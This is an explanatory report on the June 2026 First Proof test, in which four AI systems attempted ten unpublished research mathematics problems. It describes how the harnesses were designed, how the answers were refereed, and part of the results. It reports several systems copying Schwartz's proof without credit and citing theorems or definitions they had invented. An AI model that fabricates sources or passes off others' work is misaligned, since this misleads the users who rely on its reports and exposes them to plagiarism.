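# How four AI systems did on the second First Proof test of research mathematics, June 2026

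## What was the second First Proof test?

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own research. For its second batch, in May and June 2026, the project gave four AI systems the same ten problems. Mathematicians had already solved all ten but had not published the solutions. Expert referees graded the systems' proofs. One system was OpenAI's public model ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and university teams had built the other three on top of commercial models. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. The best system, ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six, though Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* gives its score as "six or seven".

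Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford, Nikhil Srivastava of Berkeley, Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin and Lauren Williams of Harvard organised the test. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives a reasoned verdict on each of the 39 answers (one system returned nothing on one problem). Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues also released the proofs, the referee reports and the systems' logs.

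These results are six months old, and the systems have improved since. In October, First Proof (2026) reported on a third batch, in which ProofCouncil, then running on OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of ten problems. The two results don't form a clean trend because both the problems and the scoring changed between batches. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, warns against pooling the two batches into one success rate.

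### Research problems, and why nobody had published the answers

To solve a proof problem, the solver has to show that a statement is true or false in enough detail for a specialist to check every step. People therefore have to grade the answers in First Proof, which is slow. FrontierMath, an earlier benchmark, avoids this by using only questions whose final answer is a whole number or a formula, which a computer can mark.

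"Research-level" means that a problem arose in research. In *First Proof* (2026), the paper that launched the project, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues wanted questions that had come up naturally in a mathematician's own work, unlike contest questions, which they considered artificial. Many of their questions were lemmas, the smaller statements that a mathematician proves on the way to a larger theorem, though lemmas can still be hard. Kolda, who contributed a problem to the first batch, writes in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that working on such problems normally requires at least a graduate student with specialised knowledge.

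Each problem in the second batch counts for one point, though the human effort behind them varied greatly. Sucharit Sarkar and two co-authors tried for two or three hours to prove the statement in Problem 7, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy spent four to five months on the work behind Problem 6.

It matters that the solutions were unpublished because a language model is a program that learns to produce text from a vast amount of existing text. If a solution is in that text, or on a website that the system can search, a correct answer may show only that the system found it. Researchers call this data contamination. The training text cannot include a solution that its author never released, but it can include closely related work. Richard Schwartz, for example, wrote Problem 2 as a variant of a theorem that he had published in 2025,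 and said that an AI system might recognise the connection and translate his old proof.

The test also covers only proving things, which is one part of what mathematicians do. The organisers consider finding good conjectures and definitions at least as important, and say they have no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI can do that.

### Some AI vocabulary

The base model is the language model that does most of a system's reasoning. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro can work as a complete system by itself, writing an answer when given a problem. A harness is software that calls one or more models many times. It might have one call write a proof, another look for mistakes and a third fix them. The harness reaches the models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another.

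AI companies charge for this by the token, a fragment of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. Google's list price for Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, was $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. Output includes the reasoning a model produces before its final answer, so a long attempt at a hard problem costs money even when the answer is wrong.

A hallucination is false output that a model presents as fact. In mathematics, this often means attributing a theorem to a real paper that doesn't contain it. A reader who trusts the citation will miss the gap in the proof.

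### The first batch

In February 2026 the First Proof team posted ten problems online, gave anyone about a week to try them with any AI system, and then released the human solutions. There was no formal grading and no check on human help. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems collectively solved at least six, but that some answers were nearly impossible to vet. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) says that the company's staff sometimes suggested which strategies to retry, asked for clearer proofs after hearing from experts, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. Kolda writes that public models solved two problems in the First Proof team's own tests. Nobody could say how much of the difference came from better models and how much from human help.

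### Choosing ten problems

The organisers decided to run everything themselves for the second batch. They announced it on 14 March and asked mathematicians for problems that needed some nonstandard insight and had a human proof of at most eight pages. The limit in February had been five pages, which Abouzaid and colleagues attributed to the technical limits of the public AI systems of the time. An expert referee checked each human proof. Contributors could not share their problems with AI systems unless the model's provider kept no copy of the conversation, an arrangement called zero data retention.

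The exception allowed a preliminary filter. Between 23 and 30 April, the problems' authors put their questions to several models through OpenRouter, a service that passes queries to different companies' models. The models were ChatGPT 5.4 and 5.5 at the "high" and "xhigh" reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit. They solved none of the ten problems the organisers finally used.

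Two other candidate problems dropped out at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a known result. An AI search on the other found a reference from which the answer followed quickly, and the problem's author asked to withdraw it. Gilbert, who wrote one of the candidates, remembers about 20 in all in *First Proof, Second Proof*. From the remaining problems, the organisers picked ten for a balance of fields, locations and difficulty, and set aside a smaller group, including Gilbert's, for the public to try later.

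The final ten, with their contributors, were:

- **Problem 1:** computability theory, the study of what algorithms can determine (Dariusz Kalociński and Theodore Slaman)
- **Problem 2:** discrete geometry, here of surfaces made from flat triangles (Richard Schwartz)
- **Problem 3:** discrete probability (Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov)
- **Problem 4:** metric geometry, the study of lengths, areas and volumes (Larry Guth)
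- **Problem 5:** stochastic partial differential equations, which describe change under random noise (Oleg Butkovsky, Jonathan Mattingly and Lorenzo Zambotti)
- **Problem 6:** lattice theory, here about regular grids of points (Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy)
- **Problem 7:** combinatorial topology, the study of shapes assembled from simple pieces (Sucharit Sarkar)
- **Problem 8:** matroids and tropical geometry, which connect combinatorics with algebraic geometry (Sam Payne and Jidong Wang)
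- **Problem 9:** algebraic combinatorics, where counting meets algebra (Sylvie Corteel and John Lentfer)
- **Problem 10:** von Neumann algebras, which generalise algebras of matrices to infinite dimensions (Srivatsav Kunnawalkam Elayavalli)

### What the filter does to a score out of ten

Several strong models had already failed on these ten problems, so a score of six out of ten does not mean that a system can prove 60% of the lemmas mathematicians come across. The same system would probably do better on an unfiltered set, but how much better is hard to say. Restoring the two discarded candidates and counting both as solved would raise the score only to eight out of twelve, or 67%. But the organisers had also asked for problems that resist standard methods, and there is no way to count the easier ones that nobody sent in.

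The filter also affected the four systems unequally. It did not include ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, because that model was not available with zero data retention. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro was System C in the test and the main base model of two of the three harnesses. The third harness, Princeton's Momus, ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had been in the filter and had failed on all ten problems. Momus was therefore the only system tested on problems that its base model was known to fail, at least within half an hour. If ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had been in the filter, the organisers would presumably have discarded any problems it solved, and the published scores would be lower.

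The filter was a weaker trial than the real test, though. Gilbert says the models made no web queries under zero data retention and invented references. A model that failed there might still succeed with a day and access to the literature.

The second batch, like the first, has ten questions, so one changed verdict moves a system's score by ten percentage points. The organisers call this batch a benchmark, although the team wrote in February that ten questions were too few to make one.

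### The runs and the refereeing

The systems ran between 28 May and 1 June. For each one, the organisers started a fresh machine on Amazon's cloud service, copied over the code and a file with the ten problems, and let the system work for up to 24 hours. Each system had one attempt and no human input after the start. The systems could go online to call their models and to fetch some material, such as papers. There was no cap on tokens, but each answer could be at most 12 pages long. Abouzaid and colleagues describe the systems' autonomy as "near-guaranteed", which is far more certain than it was in February. The one irregularity they note is that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 6 came from a separate retry.

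Only models available to the public by 28 May could take part, whether alone or inside a harness. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) notes that this rule excluded Aletheia, Google's specialised mathematics system, and the full version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. OpenAI was the only large company to enter. The test therefore measured systems that a mathematician with enough money could have used that spring, and the strongest systems inside the companies may well have done better.

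Thirty referees, three for each problem, met at Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications on 4 and 5 June. Two or three of them read each answer. The answers had random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger, so that the referees would not know which system had written them. The referees graded on a four-step scale from "essentially flawless" to rejection, and the organisers combined their recommendations into one decision per answer. The results came out on 10 June.

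### Who paid

The first batch had no outside funding for its design or running. The second needed money for computing and referees, and the organisers set up a nonprofit, the First Proof Foundation, to oversee it. Grants came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI for Math Fund, which Renaissance Philanthropy runs with support from the trading firm XTX Markets. The Simons Institute in Berkeley hosted the April meeting where mathematicians prepared the problems, and the Harvard center hosted the grading.

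Anthropic and OpenAI also gave money, and a contribution from Google.org was pending when the results appeared. The organisers had asked for donations from companies whose systems they were thinking of testing, which is a conflict of interest. They required company donations to be unrestricted. The money could go towards creating problems and assessing answers, including modest research funding for each referee, but could not pay the editorial board or the foundation's directors. Problem contributors promised to do no work for AI companies from March to September 2026.

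The referees graded blind, but the editors, who made the final decision on every answer, knew which system each animal name stood for.

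## Which four AI systems were tested, and how did they work?

The four systems were ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which OpenAI entered without a harness, and the three university harnesses. The OpenAI model's name in the API is GPT-5.5 Pro. The organisers lettered the systems A to D in the order they confirmed the entries. They labelled each answer by problem and system, so Submission 3A is ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 3.

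| System | Makers | Models | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ProofCouncil | ETH Zurich and Aarhus University | GPT-5.5 Pro, with some calls to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 | 22.9 hours |
| B: Moonshot harness | UCLA | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23.1 hours |
| C: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | OpenAI | No others | 5.8 hours |
| D: Momus | Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8 hours |

The running times reported by Abouzaid and colleagues aren't directly comparable. The harnesses worked on their problems in parallel, so 23 hours of elapsed time could include many more hours of work. The ChatGPT figure is the sum of nine separate waits, one for each problem except Problem 6, and averages about 39 minutes per problem.

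### ChatGPT 5.5 Pro: one prompt per problem

Mehtaab Sawhney of OpenAI gave the organisers a single prompt, which they used for all ten problems. They set the model's reasoning to "xhigh", the highest option, which lets it work longer before answering. In the prompt, Sawhney asks the model to consider the question carefully, work very hard, and write a complete and rigorous proof, with a proof or a careful citation for every intermediate statement. Sawhney also tells it not to return until it has a complete proof. The lemmas and theorems must be clearly stated, in a document that meets the standards of published mathematics and compiles in LaTeX, the typesetting language mathematicians use for papers.

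System C had no harness in the sense that nobody sent an answer back for correction or asked a follow-up question. But according to Scientific American, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro is several models working together inside a framework that outsiders can't inspect, so some checking may have happened inside it.

The model also seems to have read more than the prompt. According to the token counts that Abouzaid and colleagues published, its input was between 60,000 and 150,000 tokens on each of nine problems, while the prompt and a problem together come to perhaps one or two thousand. The rest was probably web pages or the output of its own tools. On Problem 6, where the answer came from a retry, the input rounds to zero, so the model may have solved that problem without looking anything up.

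### ProofCouncil: an author, a critic and outside help

Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich led the ProofCouncil team. The other members at the time of the test were Tim Gehrunger, Jasper Dekoninck and Uri Kreitner, also of ETH; Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus; and Liam Price, an independent researcher. Some press reports call their system IMProofBench, after the team's earlier benchmark. *IMProofBench* (2025) introduced that benchmark with 39 research-level proof problems, which the team developed with more than 23 mathematicians.

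Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026), in *ProofCouncil*, explain the design and print all the prompts. Its two main parts are an "author" and a "critic". Both are GPT-5.5 Pro at the xhigh setting, with different instructions. A round goes like this:

1. The author writes or revises the proof.
2. The critic reviews the new version and gives a verdict on whether it is ready.
3. If the author has asked for help, other models work on its question in the meantime.
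4. The author receives the review and any other replies, and the next round starts.

The author maintains three files, which hold the proof, research notes and a bibliography. The notes are for ideas, failed attempts and partial results, so that a later call to the model can pick up where an earlier one stopped. The author can run Python code and search the web.

OpenAI's prompt leaves no room for an incomplete answer, but ProofCouncil's instructions do, and this difference probably matters. ProofCouncil's author is also told to aim for a full solution, and to try to prove a missing lemma before listing it as a gap. If gaps remain, it must end the document with a section explaining where each one is, what it tried and what would close the gap. On Problem 4, which neither system solved, ProofCouncil submitted a partial result and labelled it as one, while ChatGPT 5.5 Pro submitted what looked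 like a full proof.

The critic acts as a strict referee. It goes through the proof paragraph by paragraph, looks up cited results online and reports anything that could affect the proof's validity. It must also reject any proof that breaks First Proof's formatting rules, such as the 12-page limit. The critic normally remembers earlier drafts and its reviews of them, so it can check whether the author has dealt with its complaints. But what it has already read and accepted also affects its later judgements, so the team wipes its memory every three rounds.

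When a critic that has seen earlier drafts accepts the proof, the harness calls a fresh critic, which gets the problem and the author's three files but not the author's comments on the draft. Before ProofCouncil accepts a proof, the fresh critic must approve it too, and the author must have declared it ready. On Problem 10, the regular critic accepted seven drafts, and fresh critics rejected all of them.

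#### Asking for help

After its first draft, the author can ask a council of three models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and another copy of GPT-5.5 Pro) one question per round. Each model reads the files and the question, then answers without seeing the others' replies. The models are instructed to act as research collaborators and suggest other approaches or related papers, since the critic already does the checking. They are also instructed to keep to about 600 words and to write "uncertain" when unsure.

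The author can also give one task per round to a computing agent, which is OpenAI's coding agent Codex running GPT-5.5 with algebra software such as SageMath and GAP. The agent has about an hour per task, can download papers, and keeps its files between rounds. In the team's trial runs, the author used the council and the computing agent in more than half of the rounds each.

#### When it stops

A run ends when any one of four things happens:

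- ProofCouncil accepts a proof.
- It reaches the maximum number of rounds.
- It spends its budget.
- It runs out of time.

The software needs some limit on rounds because it represents a run as a directed acyclic graph, a kind of flow chart in which no path leads back to an earlier step. The loop between author and critic therefore has to become a chain of fixed length. In most of the trial runs the limit was 10 rounds. For the last one the team raised it to 200, which in effect let the system work until the 24-hour deadline. ProofCouncil ran for 22.9 hours in the real test, which suggests that it used a similarly high limit there.

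If a run ends for one of the other three reasons, ProofCouncil can still submit its latest draft. Its own critic rejected its answer to Problem 3 in every round, but ProofCouncil submitted the answer this way and the referees passed it.

### An imagined problem, round by round

Suppose the task is to prove that if you choose any *n* + 1 different whole numbers from 1 to 2*n*, one of them divides another. For *n* = 2, you choose three numbers from 1 to 4. If they are 2, 3 and 4, then 2 divides 4. This is an old exercise, far easier than anything in the second batch. GPT-5.5 Pro would almost certainly solve it immediately, so the mistakes below are included only so that there are errors for the critic to find.

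In the first draft, the author claims that the chosen numbers always include some number and its double, and bases the whole proof on that claim. The critic replies that the author hasn't proved the claim, and gives the verdict "not ready".

**Round 1.** The author tries to prove the claim and fails. It asks the computing agent to test the claim for small values of *n*, and asks the council for a different way to group the numbers. For now, it lists the claim as an open issue in its draft. The critic rejects this draft too.

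**Round 2.** The computing agent replies that the claim is already false for *n* = 2, because none of the numbers 1, 3 and 4 is double another. (The original statement still holds, since 1 divides 3.) A council member suggests writing each number as an odd number times a power of 2, such as 12 = 3 × 4. The author records the failed approach in its notes and writes a new proof. Two of the chosen numbers must have the same odd part, so one is the other times a power of 2, and the smaller divides the larger. The author then marks the answer as ready.

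The critic accepts the revision because the false claim is gone. The harness then calls a fresh critic, which flags a missing explanation of why two numbers must have the same odd part.

In round 3, the author adds the missing step: there are only *n* odd numbers between 1 and 2*n*, but *n* + 1 chosen numbers, so at least two of the chosen numbers must share an odd number. It marks the answer as ready again, a fresh critic agrees, and the run ends.

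### How the ProofCouncil team prepared

The team tuned ProofCouncil on 33 open problems. They wrote to everyone in ETH's mathematics department asking for problems, and Schmitt told Castelvecchi that 30 came in within days. The other three were public problems posed by Paul Erdős. The team fixed bugs and adjusted prompts between runs.

Mathematicians returned reviews of 21 answers. They judged five to be complete solutions, and two more looked promising but still needed checking. In two others, ProofCouncil correctly solved an easier problem than the one the mathematician meant. Schmitt and colleagues point out that the critic is unlikely to catch this mistake because it interprets the problem the same way as the author. That seems right, and a fresh critic might not help, since it would be the same model given the same text.

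They also found that ProofCouncil often got stuck repairing one hole in a proof without getting closer to a solution. They write that running several author-critic pairs in parallel might have helped, but would have made an expensive system much more expensive.

### The Moonshot harness

Fourteen people at UCLA built System B. Junyi Zhang and Xinjie He are its joint first authors, and the senior members include the mathematician Terence Tao and the computer scientist Amit Sahai. The system has no connection with Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models.

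Much less is known about how it worked. Abouzaid and colleagues name its makers and base model and link to its source code, but they don't describe its steps. They do mention that the harnesses tried to check their citations. By their token counts, the Moonshot harness produced about 20 million tokens of output, more than 40 times as many as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro did alone. The harness therefore used its model very heavily, but we can't tell from the counts what it used the model for.

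Later publications give a few hints about how the harness worked. *Refuting a Conjecture of Umans and Wang on Arithmetic-Progression Divisor Covers* (He and Sahai, 2026) used several of its design ideas in the prompts for Codex, which then found the proof. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) also drew on the harness for a result in quantum cryptography. A later Scientific American article about that result describes a custom UCLA system that helps AI models pursue possible solutions and criticise them, which sounds a lot like ProofCouncil's author and critic. But Ananth and Sahai used that system later, with a newer model, and the version in the June test may have worked differently.

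### Momus and its corrupted run

Sanjeev Arora and Liam Fowl of Princeton built System D. Abouzaid and colleagues again name the base model and link to the code but don't explain the workflow. Momus produced about 78 million output tokens, more than any of the other systems.

The Momus team told the organisers that at least four calls showed signs of a timeout or race condition that had corrupted the runs. A timeout happens when a program stops waiting for a reply. A race condition happens when the result depends on which of two simultaneous processes finishes first. One sign was that the orchestrator, the part of the harness that coordinates the calls, had inserted "Disclaimer" statements into some of the outputs.

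It is hard to tell how much damage this did. A harness makes many calls on each problem, so four bad calls could have spoiled four answers or only one, and the team did not identify the affected problems in its statement. The referees passed one of Momus's ten answers. On Problems 1 and 8 it spent its effort trying to prove something false, but the base model could be at fault for that as easily as a broken run. Momus's score is probably a poor measure of what its design can or cannot do.

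### Who could enter, and who stayed out

Teams had until 14 April to contact the organisers. Abouzaid and colleagues set five conditions:

- The system had to be code that calls publicly available models through an API.
- It had to take the ten problems as LaTeX files and return its answers within 24 hours, with no further interaction.
- It had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens.
- First Proof had to be free to publish all the output, logs and code on 10 June.
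- It had to perform about as well as the best public models did with a single prompt.

A single prompt to a public model counted as a system under these rules, so OpenAI could enter without building extra software. Anyone can now read the harnesses' code, but the commercial models that did most of the reasoning remain closed.

The rules were partly a response to February, when companies tested their own systems. OpenAI conceded that its February process was "not as clean as we would like" and said it looked forward to discussing a more rigorous evaluation with the organisers.

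The first condition kept out Aletheia and the full Claude Mythos. Google's researchers had already tried Aletheia on the February problems. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists their paper about it, *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*.

Google and Anthropic could still have entered the models they were selling to the public, but according to Scientific American, only OpenAI and the three academic groups agreed to the test's protocols. Gemini and Claude were tested only as parts of the university teams' harnesses. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's score gives a baseline for ProofCouncil and the Moonshot harness, but Momus has no equivalent baseline.

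Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the test was meant as a public service, so it had to use models the public can get. But Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge mathematician who runs his own informal AI benchmarks, told Castelvecchi that he would have enjoyed seeing internal models from the three big laboratories tested, "just to see where the actual frontier currently is".

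Entries were more varied by the third batch in October. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that they included Siege, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and solved three problems, and Humanize, which has openly downloadable weights and solved none.

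## What counted as a solved problem, and did bad citations matter?

A problem counted as solved if a system's answer got one of the top two of four grades, "essentially flawless" or "minor revisions". Bad citations could keep an answer from getting the top grade, but under the grading rules they couldn't make a correct proof fail. They seriously weakened an answer only when its proof relied on a source that didn't contain what the system claimed.

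### From referee reports to one decision

The mathematicians who contributed the problems suggested referees from their own fields, and the organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find all 30. The editors decided whether an answer needed two or three referees based on how intricate it looked, relying partly on quick opinions from the problem's authors.

Abouzaid and colleagues describe the refereeing as double blind. The referees saw only the animal names, and Moskowitz reports that the organisers are keeping the referees' names secret. But the referees knew an AI system had written every answer. The blinding could stop them from favouring one system over another, but not from being too harsh or too generous to all four.

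At least one referee was also identifiable. A referee of Submission 2B noticed that the answer cited other papers on the subject and wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not." The uncited paper was Richard Schwartz's, so the referee was evidently Schwartz, who had also contributed the problem.

The organisers asked referees to give the most weight to correctness, and also to comment on novelty, writing and credit to earlier work. Referees could ask each other to clarify a point of mathematics but had to make their own judgements. The referees for Submission 8A seem to have discussed more than that, since they debated whether to reject the answer or ask for major revisions.

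The editors give no formula for combining the referees' recommendations into one decision. On 1A, one referee chose "essentially flawless" and the other "minor revisions", and the editors went with the lower grade. They also went with the lower grade on 8A, which they rejected.

### The four grades

| Grade | What it meant | Result | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essentially flawless | Any disagreements are about style | Solved | 5 |
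| Minor revisions | A few errors that are easy to correct | Solved | 12 |
| Major revisions | A flaw in carrying out the strategy, which needs significant work | Not solved | 3 |
| Reject | A strategy that nobody can clearly save | Not solved | 19 |

The organisers borrowed these grades from mathematics journals, where an author who gets "minor revisions" sends back a corrected version. The AI systems had no chance to revise, so the referees had to grade the text as it stood and estimate how much work a human would need to fix it. Scientific American calls the resulting threshold "somewhat murky" and reports that some answers were borderline.

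### When was a gap minor?

Some referees asked the editors how to tell the grades apart. For answers with a mathematical error or gap, the editors told them to consider whether they would need to review the correction or could trust a mathematician who knew the field to make it. An answer needed only minor revisions and passed if the referee could trust the mathematician; otherwise it needed major revisions and failed.

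As an invented example, suppose a proof involves adding up an infinite grid of numbers. The author adds along the rows, later switches to adding down the columns, and assumes without explanation that the total stays the same. How much the missing explanation matters depends on the numbers.

If none of the numbers is negative, the order of addition makes no difference. This is a standard theorem, and any specialist could add the missing sentence. No referee would need to see it again, so this is a minor revision.

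If the grid mixes positive and negative numbers, the order of addition can change the total. For example, a grid could have 1 in every square on the diagonal, −1 in the square directly to the right of each 1, and 0 everywhere else. Every row adds up to 0, so the total by rows is 0. The first column adds up to 1 and every other column adds up to 0, so the total by columns is 1.

The switch might still be valid for the particular grid in the proof, for instance if its numbers shrink quickly enough. But someone would have to prove that, the attempt might fail, and a careful referee would want to read the argument. In this case, the same missing sentence calls for a major revision. If the switch is wrong and the whole strategy depends on it, the proof probably deserves rejection.

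The answers had both small and large gaps. In 2B, one step looked unclear until the referees realised that it follows immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks. In 10A, a referee thought that an expert would need between two days and a week to fix everything, and the answer got a verdict of major revisions.

The test's obvious weakness is that it depends on the referee, who will call a gap minor if they happen to see how to repair it but will otherwise want to check it. It also gives a system credit for a proof that a human still has to finish. These weaknesses probably had little effect on the scores, though. The mathematics was already right in most of the 12 answers that got minor revisions, and nearly all the complaints in the editors' summaries of them are about citations, wording or notation.

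### A correct proof could not fail

The editors also told referees that a comprehensible and mathematically correct answer should be rated "minor revisions" or better, however bad its writing or citations. Abouzaid and colleagues mention this while explaining how they answered the referees' questions, so they may not have settled the rule before grading started. Gilbert's notes from the April workshop had described a stricter plan in which proofs had to cite everything properly.

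Submission 7B, from the Moonshot harness, shows how poorly written a proof could be and still count as a solution. The referees agreed that the proof was correct but below the standard for publication. It was far too long, used the word "admissible" throughout without defining it, and cited Allen Hatcher's topology textbook in a way that implied Hatcher had discovered a standard theorem. One referee called it the most poorly written of the four answers to Problem 7.

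The referees guessed that "admissible" referred to a condition in the problem statement, and the argument worked under that reading. 7B received a verdict of minor revisions and counted as solved. A journal referee could reasonably have asked for a complete rewrite.

### Copying from Schwartz

The rule mattered most on Problem 2. ProofCouncil, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro all solved it by adapting the proof in Schwartz's 2025 paper on Moebius bands, and none of them gave Schwartz proper credit.

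ProofCouncil's answer, 2A, followed the paper line by line in places. It used Schwartz's terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and even the labels B, T, D and H, but never cited the paper. Both referees objected. The editors wrote that a journal would probably reject a human author's paper immediately for this. They still gave 2A minor revisions because the proof was correct and the referees found part of its second half original and impressive.

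The Moonshot harness's 2B reproduced the same arguments, lightly disguised, with the same four labels. Its bibliography listed two older papers on Moebius bands but not Schwartz's. ChatGPT's 2C cited Schwartz, but only as background for the second half of the proof, even though the first half was the one that followed the paper closely. Both answers passed.

Momus openly cited Schwartz's theorem for the half of the problem where the others had borrowed the proof. But the theorem doesn't apply directly, and the referees rejected the answer.

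It is hard to believe that ProofCouncil and the Moonshot harness came up with Schwartz's labels independently. The case is less clear for Problem 1, where the referees criticised the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT for not mentioning related work by the logician Turetsky, who used a similar technique. One referee said this would be "a serious and very concerning oversight" if the system had known about the work. A system can reinvent a technique, and the answer alone may not show whether it did.

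### Citation faults by system

Abouzaid and colleagues include a table of the citation faults that referees found. An answer is marked "missing" if it left out a work that it should have cited, "incorrect" if a citation was wrong, didn't support the claim or was hallucinated, and "both" if it had faults of both types. Counted by system, the results are:

| System | Missing only | Incorrect only | Both | Answers with a fault |
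|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 of 9 |
| Moonshot harness | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 of 10 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 5 | 2 | 9 of 10 |
| Momus | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 of 10 |

The ChatGPT row includes 4C, where the editors' written decision describes an invented theorem. The counts are minimums, because the written decisions mention a few other problems, such as the misleading textbook citation in 7B. Momus's low count doesn't mean it cited sources well. Its answer to Problem 9 had no bibliography, and its only citation was to the wrong paper. Referees who have already found a fatal error have little reason to check the references.

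ChatGPT had incorrect citations in seven answers, while the two harnesses built mainly on the same model, ProofCouncil and the Moonshot harness, had them in two each (three for Moonshot if 7B counts). All three systems had missing citations in four answers each. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that incorrect citations are easier for a program to catch than missing ones. A program can look up a cited paper and check whether the claimed result is there. To find a missing citation, it has to search the literature for work that resembles the proof.

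### Which faults could sink a proof?

Leaving out a source doesn't make a proof invalid. Of the 11 answers whose only citation fault was a missing source, eight passed, and the editors rejected the other three for mathematical reasons. Two of the eight, 5A and 6C, were graded "essentially flawless". The Moonshot harness and ChatGPT lost the top grade on Problem 1 because of missing citations, so the editors don't seem to have treated this fault consistently. The inconsistency didn't affect the scores, since both grades were passes.

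A missing citation can still make a proof harder to check. In 9A, ProofCouncil listed the right papers in the bibliography but didn't cite them in the text, and called some results "standard" when they came from recent papers. A referee then had to work out which paper supported which step.

Only three of the 13 answers with an incorrect citation passed. Often the system had cited a source for a step it hadn't proved. On Problem 3, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT each relied on two lemmas that it attributed to published work. The referees concluded that the cited sources didn't contain these lemmas, and they found a counterexample to one of the Moonshot harness's. A slightly weaker version of one of ChatGPT's lemmas would imply a form of a conjecture that is still open.

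These faults can be hard to spot. In 5C, ChatGPT cited a real result but claimed that its conclusion holds everywhere, when the result allows some exceptions. That difference was the main difficulty of the problem, and the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find the error. Nikhil Srivastava, one of the organisers, told Moskowitz that some answers gave plenty of citations for routine steps but less detail on the hardest ones.

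Sometimes the cited material didn't exist. In 4C, ChatGPT invented a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to a real paper by the problem's author. In 10D, Momus invented a definition of the central concept and cited a paper written before anyone had defined that concept in the generality the problem needed.

The label "incorrect" also covers much milder mistakes. In 2C, ChatGPT credited a construction to a 1930 paper, but that paper's version was less smooth than the proof required. The version it needed is in a 1977 paper. The referees did not lower the grade because an author could easily correct the reference.

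### Should uncredited copying have failed?

The case for grading only the mathematics is that the organisers wanted to know whether AI systems could prove things. A proof that fails to credit Schwartz can still be valid, and adding the reference is quick once someone has pointed it out. A single grade for mathematics and citation would also be hard to interpret, because a low score could reflect problems with either.

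The scores would have depended heavily on how strict the rule was. If the editors had failed 2A, 2B and 2C for copying, ProofCouncil, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT would each have lost one point, and their order would have stayed the same. But if they had failed every answer with a citation fault in the table above, ProofCouncil and the Moonshot harness would have solved two problems each, and ChatGPT and Momus one each. Those scores would have been a very poor measure of which problems each system could prove.

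A missing citation hides what the system did. Someone who didn't know Schwartz's paper would think that ProofCouncil had invented the argument in the first half of 2A, when it had translated an existing one. Schwartz had said before the test that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that didn't resemble his own. Mathematicians want to learn from a test like this, among other things, whether a system invented an argument or translated one.

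Missing citations are also a practical problem for mathematicians who use these systems, because they can't add a reference they don't know is missing and will get the blame for plagiarism if they publish the result. According to Moskowitz, all the systems were instructed to cite carefully. Lauren Williams told Castelvecchi that the lack of citations was "egregious", and told Scientific American that "if it was a human, one might call it plagiarism." She hopes mathematicians will press AI companies to do better.

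The organisers' rule seems right for deciding whether a system had proved the statement, but the grade's name is misleading. "Minor revisions" sounds like a paper that is nearly ready to publish, and a journal would probably have rejected 2A. The organisers should mark correctness separately from credit to earlier work.

### New rules in October

In First Proof's third batch, about 30 referees again reviewed the answers double blind, but this time they scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately (*Third Batch Benchmark*, 2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that the correctness scale ran from −1 to 1 and that an answer counted as correct at 0.5 or above.

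An answer like 2A could now get full marks for its mathematics and a bad mark for attribution. Attribution is still a problem. First Proof reports that only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its answers got negative average scores for exposition.

The other change was negative marks for wrong answers, which First Proof introduced to encourage systems to give no answer instead of a wrong one. The June test had no such incentive. ProofCouncil acknowledged that its answer to Problem 4 was only partial, while ChatGPT's answer relied on an invented theorem. Both received "reject" and zero points, the same score as giving no answer.

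In October, a blank scored zero and a wrong answer could score below zero. If correct answers scored 1 and wrong ones −1, answering would raise a system's expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. Anthropic's entry, Siege, left five problems blank.

The penalty doesn't affect the headline result, though. "Nine out of ten" is the number of answers that scored at least 0.5, and a wrong answer adds nothing to that number whether it scores 0 or −1. A team that cares only about that number can still guess on every problem.

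## Which problems did each system solve?

ProofCouncil solved six of the ten problems, the Moonshot harness and ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved five each, and Momus solved one. The table gives the editors' decision on every answer. "Flawless" (short for "essentially flawless") and "minor" are the passing grades.

| Problem | ProofCouncil | Moonshot harness | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Momus | Systems that solved it |
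|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: computability theory | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject | 3 |
| 2: discrete geometry | Minor | Minor | Minor | Reject | 3 |
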